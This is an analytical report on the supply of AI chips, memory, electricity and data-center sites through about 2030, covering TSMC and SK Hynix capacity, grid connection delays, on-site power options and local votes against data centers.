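TSMC has about 20 fabs under way, compared with its usual four or five, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. It can add capacity quickly. In October it announced an extra 3nm fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. It is also converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips, which requires no new construction, according to 张's transcript of the October investor call.

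Equipment makers are struggling to keep up. By July, TSMC expected to buy 90% more equipment for 2026 than it had forecast at the end of 2025, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). Jeffrey Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, called the supply chain unprepared. TSMC doesn't plan to start using ASML's newest EUV machines until 2030, so they won't help soon.

### How the shortage moves

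The scarcest input limits AI chip production, and which input is scarcest can change. Suppose the industry has enough logic dies for 20 million AI chips a year, enough packaging capacity for 11 million and enough memory for 10 million. It can make only 10 million chips because of the memory limit. If memory makers double their output, the industry can still make only 11 million, because packaging becomes the limit.

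Packaging held back Nvidia's sales in 2023, when TSMC could process only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month with CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology. TSMC raised that to between 65,000 and 75,000 by the end of 2025, but by then high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had become a bottleneck too. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. To double their output, they could have outbid phone makers for the extra logic dies, but they would have needed at least 180% of the world's HBM supply.

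The 90% figure isn't strong evidence of a shortage, because almost nothing except AI chips uses HBM, and they would take nearly all of it even in a glut. Prices are better evidence. HBM prices spiked in early 2026 as demand exceeded supply, according to a later note from Epoch AI.

Logic dies have since become scarce as well. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, TSMC's 3nm and 2nm production and its CoWoS packaging were in short supply in September, and Nvidia and Apple held most of the capacity. In October, Wei said he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept asking for more while TSMC was expanding (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

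Memory is probably still the main bottleneck. SK Hynix told investors in October that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). Some of those requests may be inflated, but some buyers are also changing their designs to use shorter memory stacks. These changes are better evidence of a shortage, because chip designers have little reason to give up memory unless they can't get enough of it. From 1,200 memory dies, SK Hynix can make 100 stacks of 12 or 150 stacks of eight. If each die in the shorter stack held a third more data, the stack would hold only 11% less than the taller one.

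### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates how many chips companies sell, because most of them don't publish the numbers. For Nvidia and AMD, it splits reported revenue among chip models and divides each share by the model's estimated price. For Google's TPUs, it uses the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. It also covers chips from Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. It then converts every chip to H100-equivalents based on peak speed. For example, it counts the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100s.

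Epoch AI's method can overcount chips. If Nvidia charged more per chip to cover the cost of memory and Epoch AI missed the change, it would mistake the higher revenue for more chips. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that owners retire, though this matters little while most chips are new.

By this count, quarterly sales of computing power have doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. Sales grew sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 went on sale and the first version of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy the chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI thinks it may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

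Nvidia began shipping Rubin racks in the quarter that ended in October. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, 12% more than in the last one. But secwatch.observer notes that the current quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, after total revenue grew 20% in the previous quarter. Nvidia usually beats its forecasts, so this is only a weak sign of a slowdown.

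Most of the recent growth came from making more chips. TSMC's average packaging capacity roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so each packaged wafer must have provided about 25% more computing power for total computing power to grow 2.5-fold. Similarly, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose about 65% in one quarter while their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the average chip became about 21% more powerful.

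Total production of chips and memory grows much more slowly than that. TSMC expects its revenue to rise about 44% in 2026, and SK Hynix expects the market for DRAM, the type of memory inside HBM, to grow by around 25% in 2027. AI has been able to grow faster by taking capacity from phones, personal computers and ordinary servers, but this can't go on for long. If AI started with 20% of all memory and needed twice as much every year, while total output grew by 25% a year, it would need more than the entire output within four years.

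| Year | Total memory | Used for AI | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| After one year | 125 | 40 | 85 |
| After two years | 156 | 80 | 76 |
| After three years | 195 | 160 | 35 |

The starting share is invented, but any plausible number would give a similar pattern. AI's needs hardly affect anyone else in the first year, but by the third year they leave less than half the original supply for all other uses. Phone and computer makers would compete hard for memory well before then. The supply of AI chips can therefore probably keep growing at about its recent rate through 2027. Sustaining that rate until 2030 would require many more memory fabs, chips that use less memory for the same work, or other customers willing to do without.

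### Who profits from scarcity

A year ago, Nvidia was clearly the most profitable company in the supply chain. SK Hynix has since overtaken it by operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business.

| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth from a year earlier | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (to October 25) | $115.8 billion | 103% | 67% |
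| SK Hynix | about $79 billion | 328% | 80% |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | 41% | 59% |

SK Hynix earned an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter, more than twice TSMC's (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Its margin has risen from about 47% a year earlier. Much of the increase came from ordinary memory for servers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes up around three times as much wafer space per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves less space for other memory and raises the price of that memory too.

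Memory was already the largest component cost of an AI chip before this year's price rises. Its share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, according to Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Newer chips carry more memory, so not all of the shift comes from higher prices.

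In August, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, lowered the company's expected gross margin for next year to 72–73% after it absorbed some of the cost increases (Moriarty (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*). Nvidia's forecast of 71–72% for the current quarter means about $4.3 billion less gross profit than it would earn at the last quarter's margin. Some of the decline may come from the expense of starting Rubin production, since rack-sized systems combine parts with very different costs (Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

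TSMC makes about 90% of advanced logic chips and could surely charge more than it does, but it seems to prefer steady prices and long customer relationships. Memory prices follow the market, so a shortage raises memory makers' profits much sooner. TSMC's margin fell from the previous quarter, mainly because of the cost of starting 2nm production (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, 2026). TSMC expects its more expensive overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years.

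### Why memory makers expand slowly

SK Hynix could clearly afford to expand faster than it plans to. Its operating margin is 80%, which would normally lead a company to build as fast as it could. It plans to increase its capital spending considerably in 2027, but it will also return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, more than TSMC's entire capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion for that year.

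Memory is in short supply partly for technical reasons. SK Hynix's managers say supply doesn't grow in proportion to the number of fabs, because high-bandwidth memory takes more steps to make and shrinking the circuits yields less extra memory than it used to. They expect the shortage to last through 2030.

The memory industry has a history of busts. One company's memory is much like another's, and a fab costs so much to build that its owner keeps it running even at very low prices. When prices are high, all the makers expand, and their new fabs open at about the same time. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. SK Hynix's operating profit fell 87% in 2019, after a record year, and in 2023 the company had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won.

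SK Hynix now wants its customers to share that risk. It has signed long-term contracts, usually for five years, with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices can move only within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, thinks the old cycle of boom and bust is giving way, "for now", to a business limited by supply. The contracts provide real protection, but they leave almost half the capacity uncovered. SK Hynix's claim that it is effectively sold out through 2029 includes sales it is still negotiating.

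The company can also stop its expansion partway if demand weakens. It will put up the shells of new fabs early, open the cleanrooms inside them in stages, and install equipment only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. A finished shell shortens the wait for new capacity if demand keeps growing, and costs far less than a fully equipped fab if it doesn't.

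TSMC has become less cautious. It normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its target, but it is still adding capacity for 3nm. It has also sent staff to check progress on construction and power supplies at American data centers, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the results were good. Such visits can show whether customers will be able to switch the chips on, but not whether they will earn enough from them to order more.

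### What could suddenly cut supply

A war over Taiwan or a Chinese blockade would do the most damage. TSMC's new fabs will reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan only slowly, since 13 of the 18 or 19 planned for the next few years are there. Chips made abroad can still depend on Taiwan too. When TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

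A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging any fabs, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, generates close to half of its electricity from natural gas, and stores only a couple of weeks' supply of gas. In October, its government was watching for large Chinese military drills, according to Focus Taiwan. China holds such drills often, so they are weak evidence that a war is coming, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds.

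If Taiwan's exports stopped, spending on AI servers would collapse because there would be none to buy, and the price of renting existing chips would soar. AI would still progress at 40% to 65% of its current pace in a year without deliveries, according to the earlier estimates. The collapse in spending would reflect a shortage of supply rather than weak demand, but it could still bankrupt companies that borrowed to build data centers and then can't get the servers to fill them.

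Memory supply faces a similar risk in South Korea. SK Hynix held about 57% of the HBM market in late 2025, according to the newsletter Memorandum, but Bernstein estimates that its main rival, Samsung, overtook it in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Having both suppliers gives buyers some protection if one has trouble with a new product, but not if a conflict affects the whole country.

Export controls have mostly changed who gets the chips. While chips are scarce, other customers will buy whatever China can't. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Nvidia's latest forecast includes no sales of data center chips to China, so tighter American controls on finished chips would have little effect on the revenue it expects.

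Export controls on chipmaking materials and equipment could reduce the total supply of chips. China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which chipmakers and their equipment suppliers use. American export licenses also affect SK Hynix's large memory plant in Wuxi, China. If that plant couldn't get new tools, ordinary memory would become scarcer, and SK Hynix might have to switch some of its Korean production from HBM to ordinary memory.

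Shortages of minor materials and components can also hold up production. On TSMC's October call, an analyst noted that lasers for data center networks were in short supply and asked about the supply of ABF, an insulating film in the base of most advanced chips. A Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all of the world's ABF. Fabs also need helium, much of which comes from Qatar. Companies can often get through a few months of such a shortage with stocks and substitutes, so most of these problems would probably delay deliveries by a quarter or two, whereas recovering from the loss of TSMC's fabs would take years.

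### If the factories open as demand slows

Many of the new factories are due to start production within about two years of each other.

| When | New capacity |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | SK Hynix's M15X memory plant reaches full output |
| First half of 2027 | TSMC opens a 3nm fab in Tainan |
| Third quarter of 2027 | TSMC's second Arizona fab starts making 3nm chips |
| During 2027 | TSMC more than doubles its 2nm capacity, and SK Hynix opens its first fab in Yongin |
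| 2028 | TSMC opens more 3nm fabs in Tainan and Japan and starts production of its next generation, A14 |

Suppliers based these projects on forecasts that may be too high. SK Hynix expects the world's cloud companies to increase their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, while Fitzgerald's figure of a trillion dollars for the four largest American spenders implies growth of about 37%. The forecasts cover different groups of companies, which may explain part of the gap. But if suppliers planned for 60% growth and spending grew by only 37%, about 14% of their planned output would have no buyer.

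A surplus of that size could cut memory prices by far more than 14%, because each maker would rather accept a low price than leave a fab idle. At an operating margin of 80%, SK Hynix could halve its prices and still have a margin of 60%, though its operating profit would fall by about 63%. Its contracts would slow the fall in prices. Phone and computer makers would probably slow it too, by buying more memory once they could afford it.

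Chip supply could also grow faster than data centers can get the electricity to run the chips. SK Hynix doesn't expect this, since it says cloud companies will have secured more than twice as much power in 2027 as in 2026.

Nvidia has taken on much of its suppliers' risk. Based on its forecast revenue and margin, it spends about $37 billion a quarter making its products. At that rate, its $390 billion of supply commitments would cover more than ten quarters of production. It will use up those supplies much sooner if its sales keep doubling every year, but if sales level off, it will have to cut prices, renegotiate with its suppliers or pay for parts it doesn't need.

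Cheaper chips would lower the cost of new data centers. Memory made up 63% of component costs in late 2025, so halving its price would have cut the component bill for an average AI chip by more than 30%, and competition from Google and Amazon would press Nvidia to pass some of the saving on to buyers. Total spending on infrastructure could then fall even if companies installed as many chips as before. Owners who had bought at peak prices would have to compete with newer data centers that cost less to build. The first sign of a surplus would probably be SK Hynix finishing the shells of new fabs and then delaying the installation of equipment.

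## How fast electricity and sites can be added

Builders can now finish a large data center sooner than many grids can connect it. The biggest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The International Energy Agency finds that a new grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. A company that wants to start running new chips in 2028 therefore needs to have already arranged most of the electricity for them.

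### What a site needs before it can run

Electricity usually reaches a data center over high-voltage lines. Transformers at the site lower the voltage, and switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, directs the current and cuts it off when something fails. Inside the building, batteries cover short interruptions and cooling equipment removes heat. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

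The IEA's estimates of the waiting times vary a great deal:

| What the site needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to five to ten years in many places |
| New transmission line, if the grid needs one | Four to eight years in advanced economies |
| Gas turbines | About five years |
| Transformers | Two to three years |
| Construction of the data center itself | One to two years |

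The last row includes cooling, switchgear and electrical work, if the builder ordered early and found enough electricians. Transformers make up only about 5% of a site's cost, but one that arrives a year late can hold up everything else.

Land is plentiful, but builders want sites near power lines, fiber-optic cables and skilled workers. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) shows that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

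Grid connections take so long partly because the grid operator has to study each request before construction starts. It checks whether its lines and power plants could safely serve the new site even when demand peaks and some equipment has failed. If they couldn't, someone has to add lines or substations. When one developer drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for others in the queue. Residents' objections can also add delay.

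### What the IEA expects by 2030

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That would raise average power use from 55 GW to 114 GW. Earlier in the year, the IEA had projected 950 TWh.

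The new figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. That scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will keep all their promises (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). The outlook lists slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

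The IEA's projection already allows for these limits, so it is a better guide to what the industry can build than to what customers want. It also implies that computing power will grow more slowly than it does now. The IEA expects AI data centers to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or about 25% more each year. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten months. Computing per watt at the largest sites therefore rises about 43% a year. If efficiency improved at that rate across the whole industry, its computing power would grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

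The slowdown would have to begin soon, since AI data centers' electricity use grew 50% in 2025. The IEA may simply be too cautious.

The agency's spending forecast is cautious too. It expects about $4 trillion of investment in data centers by 2030 (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*), which averages $800 billion a year worldwide over five years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone plan to spend nearly that much in 2026, though not all of that is for data centers. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline puts AI infrastructure spending at about $6 trillion over the same five years. The two totals don't cover exactly the same things, but if the IEA is right about what the industry can build, a good part of that $6 trillion will be spent after 2030 or not at all.

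### Plans that exceed the grid

In Texas, requests to connect large new users of electricity rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. Data centers accounted for about three quarters of the earlier total. Texas's record peak demand is 85 GW. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Asianet Newsable lists Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland among other places where plans far exceed what the grid can support.

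These totals overstate what companies will build. A developer unsure where it can get power has good reason to apply in several places and build in only one. Many grid operators now demand larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which should remove some speculative requests. But even if only a quarter of the requests in Texas led to new demand, the state would still need 58 GW more, about two thirds of its record peak demand.

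The largest AI projects are a smaller and probably more reliable group. Morales reports that the IEA counts 93 of them, with about 50 GW of projected capacity. If they ran at three quarters of that capacity, they would use about 330 TWh a year, nearly two thirds of the growth the IEA expects in electricity use by all data centers by 2030.

Part of the power shortage comes from data centers reserving more power than they use. The US-based Electric Power Research Institute found that the large cloud facilities it examined drew an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity, while smaller facilities shared by several companies drew 57%. Grid operators can't simply give the rest to other customers, because the owners may need it once they have filled their buildings with servers.

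### The price of power and the price of waiting

A gigawatt of demand at full load uses 8.76 TWh a year. At $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh), that electricity costs about $0.7 billion.

The site itself costs much more. Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power comes to about $32 billion per gigawatt of total power, if cooling and other equipment add a fifth to the load. Suppose that 60% of the money buys chips that last five years, the rest buys assets that last 20 years, and investors require a return of 10%. To recover an investment of C over n years at a return of r, the owner needs a yearly payment of

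C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

| | Investment | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $19.2 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Buildings and other equipment | $12.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Electricity at $80 per MWh | | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $32 billion | $7.3 billion |

Doubling the price of electricity adds just under 10% to the total cost, so builders will accept very expensive power if it lets them open sooner.

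Waiting costs far more. Rent under the TPU contract described earlier is about $10 billion a year per gigawatt of total power, so one month's rent is more than a year's electricity bill. Chips sitting in a warehouse cost their owner about $14 million a day.

At that rent, an owner could pay about $390 per MWh for power and still cover the cost of capital, leaving aside staff and maintenance. If rents fell 30%, it could pay at most $49. Sites with expensive power therefore make sense during a shortage but would be among the first to lose money in a glut.

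### Ways around the queue

Many American data center developers plan to generate their own electricity from natural gas. xAI started its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 400 MW of gas turbines on site and cut back on them when a 150 MW grid connection became available.

Running a site entirely on its own turbines is harder. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines because they break down and need maintenance. With less reliable turbines, the electricity costs $180 to $220 per MWh in the United States. At $200, a gigawatt site pays about $1 billion a year more than it would at $80, a difference covered by less than six weeks' rent.

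The wait for gas turbines is the bigger problem. Orders rose 70% in 2025, only partly because of data centers, and manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year. With a five-year wait, a turbine ordered now would arrive around the end of 2031. Some developers use smaller gas engines or fuel cells instead. In June, Kauf put the American pipeline of on-site gas projects at 47 GW, but satellite images suggest that only about a fifth of such projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity to be running worldwide by 2030.

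Gas plants also struggle to follow sudden changes in an AI data center's demand, which happen because thousands of chips start and stop work together during training. In one case, demand from part of a data center jumped from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, while a typical small gas turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output. Batteries can respond almost instantly, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* calls them a critical technology for the next generation of AI data centers.

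Developers can usually install batteries within a year or two, much sooner than turbines. By 2030, data centers could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries. But most run down within hours, so they can power a site through an evening peak but not through a week of short supply. Trade restrictions on batteries and their components could also slow deliveries.

Accepting less reliable service may be the cheapest way to connect sooner. Some grid operators offer flexible connections, which let a site start earlier if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power. A site that shut down completely for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, would lose about $100 million in rent, while waiting one month for a full connection would cost eight times as much.

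*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) estimates that American power systems could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut 0.25% of their annual consumption. That is more than the growth in average data-centre demand that the IEA expects worldwide by 2030. The estimate leaves out local limits on power lines, so the practical figure must be lower. Operators can pause training for a few hours, but customers using a model expect an answer, so during a cut operators have to run those requests on batteries or move them to another site.

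Restarting closed nuclear plants adds power sooner than building new ones, but few are in good enough condition to restart. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor closed in 2019, and its owner planned to restart it in 2027. Google has a similar agreement for a 615 MW plant in Iowa, with a restart planned for 2029. Together, the two plants would supply less than 1.5 GW.

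Contracts with reactors that are already running add no electricity unless they keep a plant from closing. Developers have announced about 45 GW of small modular reactors, which would be built in sections in factories, to power data centers. The IEA expects the first commercial ones to start only around 2030.

Companies can also build abroad, but they often have to join a queue there too. The grids in Britain, Denmark and Finland already have more requests than they can serve, and on-site power in Europe would cost $190 to $300 per MWh because gas is so expensive. Developers plan almost 10 GW in the Middle East, which is a lot for a region with so few data centers now. Most of these very large foreign projects are at an early stage. War is another risk, since attackers have targeted data centers in conflict zones. Foreign sites also compete with American ones for the same turbines and transformers.

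### Whether chips are waiting for electricity

*Energy and the AI buildout*, by the investment company BlackRock, predicts that existing capacity, projects under way and temporary solutions will provide enough power through 2027. It expects supply to tighten after that, with "modest shortfalls" in 2029 and 2030 that incentives and innovation will cover. Like Yardeni, BlackRock thinks the delays reduce the risk of overbuilding.

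BlackRock's forecast for the later years is hard to reconcile with the IEA's. BlackRock says data centers will need about 148 GW of additional power capacity by the end of the decade, and its chart covers only the United States. That is almost twice the 78 GW or so that the IEA's projection implies for the whole world, if data centers use three quarters of their capacity. BlackRock's data also end in January 2026, before the Hormuz crisis disrupted world energy markets, and the company sells investments that do well if the boom continues.

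The best-known report of chips lying idle for lack of power comes from Nadella. On the BG2 podcast in the fall of 2025, he said that Microsoft could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, and that this was already his problem. He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling. News reports then cited the remark as evidence of an electricity shortage.

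Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting or for how long. He was also answering worries about a glut of computing power, so he had a reason to stress scarcity. Still, a chief executive gains little by admitting that expensive equipment is in storage. Microsoft blamed its latest cut to capital spending on late deliveries of capacity, which suggests that the problem remained a year later. In both statements, the company didn't distinguish a lack of electricity from unfinished construction.

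His account and BlackRock's are compatible, because a country can have enough power in total while some buildings still lack a substation. BlackRock writes that the challenge after 2027 will be how quickly money turns into working capacity.

Electricity probably won't limit the industry as a whole through 2027. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year until then. In the IEA's central projection, the industry adds about 20 GW a year by 2030, so even unlimited electricity would not allow a much larger buildout at first. China has found it easier to add electricity than to get advanced chips. Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

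Electricity is already the limit in places such as Northern Virginia and for companies whose sites are behind schedule. It could become the main limit worldwide around 2028, when many of the new chip and memory factories will be producing but turbines ordered today will still be years from delivery.

### How late power could stop chip orders

Suppose a company receives enough chips each year for 2 GW of data centers but can connect only 1.5 GW. It expects to catch up, so it keeps accepting chips for two years. In the third year it gives up on catching up and uses the chips it has stored.

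| Year | Chips delivered | Chips switched on | In storage at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 GW | 1.5 GW | 0.5 GW |
| 2 | 2.0 GW | 1.5 GW | 1.0 GW |
| 3 | 0.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 0 |

A 25% shortfall in power cuts chip deliveries by 75% in the third year, even though the company switches on as many chips as before and its customers want more. By the end of the second year, it has about $19 billion of chips in storage. These chips lose value because newer ones do more work per watt. A company short of electricity may even leave the old chips in storage and use its limited power for new ones.

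Orders would fall this steeply across the whole industry only if many companies misjudged their connection dates at the same time. Companies usually know about delays months ahead and can postpone deliveries, which would spread out the fall. Large cloud companies can also send chips to another site or rent space. A neocloud with one late data center can't easily do either, and its customer may have the right to cancel.

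The scenario becomes more likely if chipmakers expand as planned while transformers, turbines and grid connections take as long to get as they do now. Nvidia might then lend customers money, or help them find power, to keep its orders from falling. It would keep shipping chips for a time, but more of them would end up in storage.

Companies rarely report how many chips they have in storage, but their accounts show how much they have spent on equipment that isn't yet in service. If that figure rose much faster than their working capacity for several quarters, it would be a warning that chips were waiting for electricity or sites. Another sign would be unused chips selling at a discount while rents for chips already in operation stayed high.

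## Local opposition, regulation and safety limits

A company with chips, money and a grid connection still needs permission to build. In the United States, local and state governments hold most of the power to refuse permission.

| Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|
| City councils and county boards | Refuse to rezone land, deny permits, or pass a moratorium (a temporary halt to approvals) |
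| Local voters | Ban data centers or overturn a council's decision, where state law allows such votes |
| State legislatures | End tax breaks, pause construction statewide, or limit what towns may forbid |
| State utility regulators | Set what a data center pays for power and decide whether a utility may build plants for it |
| Federal government | Set rules for wholesale power markets, and override state and local law if Congress agrees |

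Zoning is usually the first obstacle, because many large sites are on farmland. In September 2025, the council of Harwood, North Dakota, rezoned 320 acres of farmland so that the developer Applied Digital could build a multibillion-dollar data center (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Residents had objected to the noise, traffic, water use and likely effect on their electricity bills. New local rules rarely stop a project that already has its permits, so opposition mostly affects sites that would open in 2028 or later.

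### What voters decided

Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections, counted 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026. Voters took the side against data centers in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks the results down by type:

| Measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans, approved | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
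| Partial bans, approved | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratoria, approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees, approved | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Non-binding statements of opposition, approved | 2 | Illinois |
| Rezoning, permission or terms for particular sites, defeated | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Non-binding statements of support, defeated | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
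| Stricter review of large projects, defeated | 1 | North Dakota |

The evidence supports Ballotpedia's count of 41 measures over the 45 given in a headline in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. The types add up to 41, which also fits Ballotpedia's total for the year, and the totals of 21 for Ohio and seven for Illinois match those in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

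Still, the "40 of 41" figure is less significant than it sounds. Nine of the 40 results have no legal force, and four more are rezoning votes in one city, Wilmington, Ohio. Measures also reach the ballot only where someone cares enough to put them there, so the results don't show that 98% of American towns would refuse a data center. None of the measures was in Texas, Virginia or Georgia, where developers want to build a great deal.

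Local bans leave little room for AI data centers where they apply. The Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury voted to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of the power used by a one-gigawatt site. Statewide, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

Harwood was the exception on November 3, when its voters rejected the stricter reviews by 325 to 105. But the rule wouldn't have affected Applied Digital's project, and the mayor said the vote was not simply a referendum on data centers.

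McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, reports that six earlier votes also went against data centers, bringing the year's total against them to 46 of 47 by mid-November. On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two bond measures for a site that the developer Serverfarm is already building. The city may now issue up to $55 billion in bonds, according to Platt (2026) in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. Clarksville and Harwood show that some towns will side with a developer, at least once a project is under way, though neither vote decided whether a data center could be built.

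Statewide elections may matter more than all of these measures. In Texas, Democrats won the governorship and a majority in the state House. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, but as a federal senator he will have no vote on it. The research group Good Jobs First expects the exemption to cost about $3.3 billion.

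Losing the sales tax exemption would hurt developers much less than a moratorium. Texas's 6.25% state sales tax on the $26 billion of servers and networking for a gigawatt of IT power would be $1.6 billion, or about 4% of the site's cost. At the rents described earlier, a seven-week delay costs the owner as much.

### Who pays for the electricity

Many opponents blame data centers for raising their electricity bills. American household electricity prices are 32% above their 2019 level, according to *Powering the digital economy*, a March 2026 VoxEU column by Bank of Italy economists Ferriani and Gazzani. They found that electricity costs more in parts of the country with more data center capacity, but warn that this correlation doesn't show what caused the higher prices.

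A new data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity prices. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so it charges everyone $100 per MWh. A data center then adds 2 TWh of sales.

| Extra cost of serving the data center | Price for everyone | Change |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million a year | $92 per MWh | down 8% |
| $200 million a year | $100 per MWh | none |
| $300 million a year | $108 per MWh | up 8% |
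| $300 million a year, but the data center closes | $130 per MWh | up 30% |

A data center helps pay for the existing grid, which lowers other customers' rates, but it may also need new lines and power plants. If it closes early, the other customers have to pay for those. In *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, Roberts (2026) interviewed two analysts at the Brattle Group, a consulting firm. They estimate that a large new user can cut other customers' rates by up to 6% or raise them by up to 9%. They think regulators control most of the factors that determine whether rates rise or fall.

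Studies of what has happened so far disagree even about the direction:

- EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, found that data centers lowered average household rates by roughly 6% between 2019 and 2024.
- Rutgers' *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) found no statistically significant effect on bills at the level of whole utilities.
- An MIT working paper found that data centers had raised household rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).
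- Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania compared 42 utilities that serve 385 data centers with an estimate of what prices would otherwise have been. They attribute $1.70 per MWh of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025 to data centers, and $5.40 of the rise in industrial prices, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*.
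- Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026), in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, found that ten data centers raise local prices by 13% and that a single hyperscale site raises them by 4%, with households hit harder than businesses.

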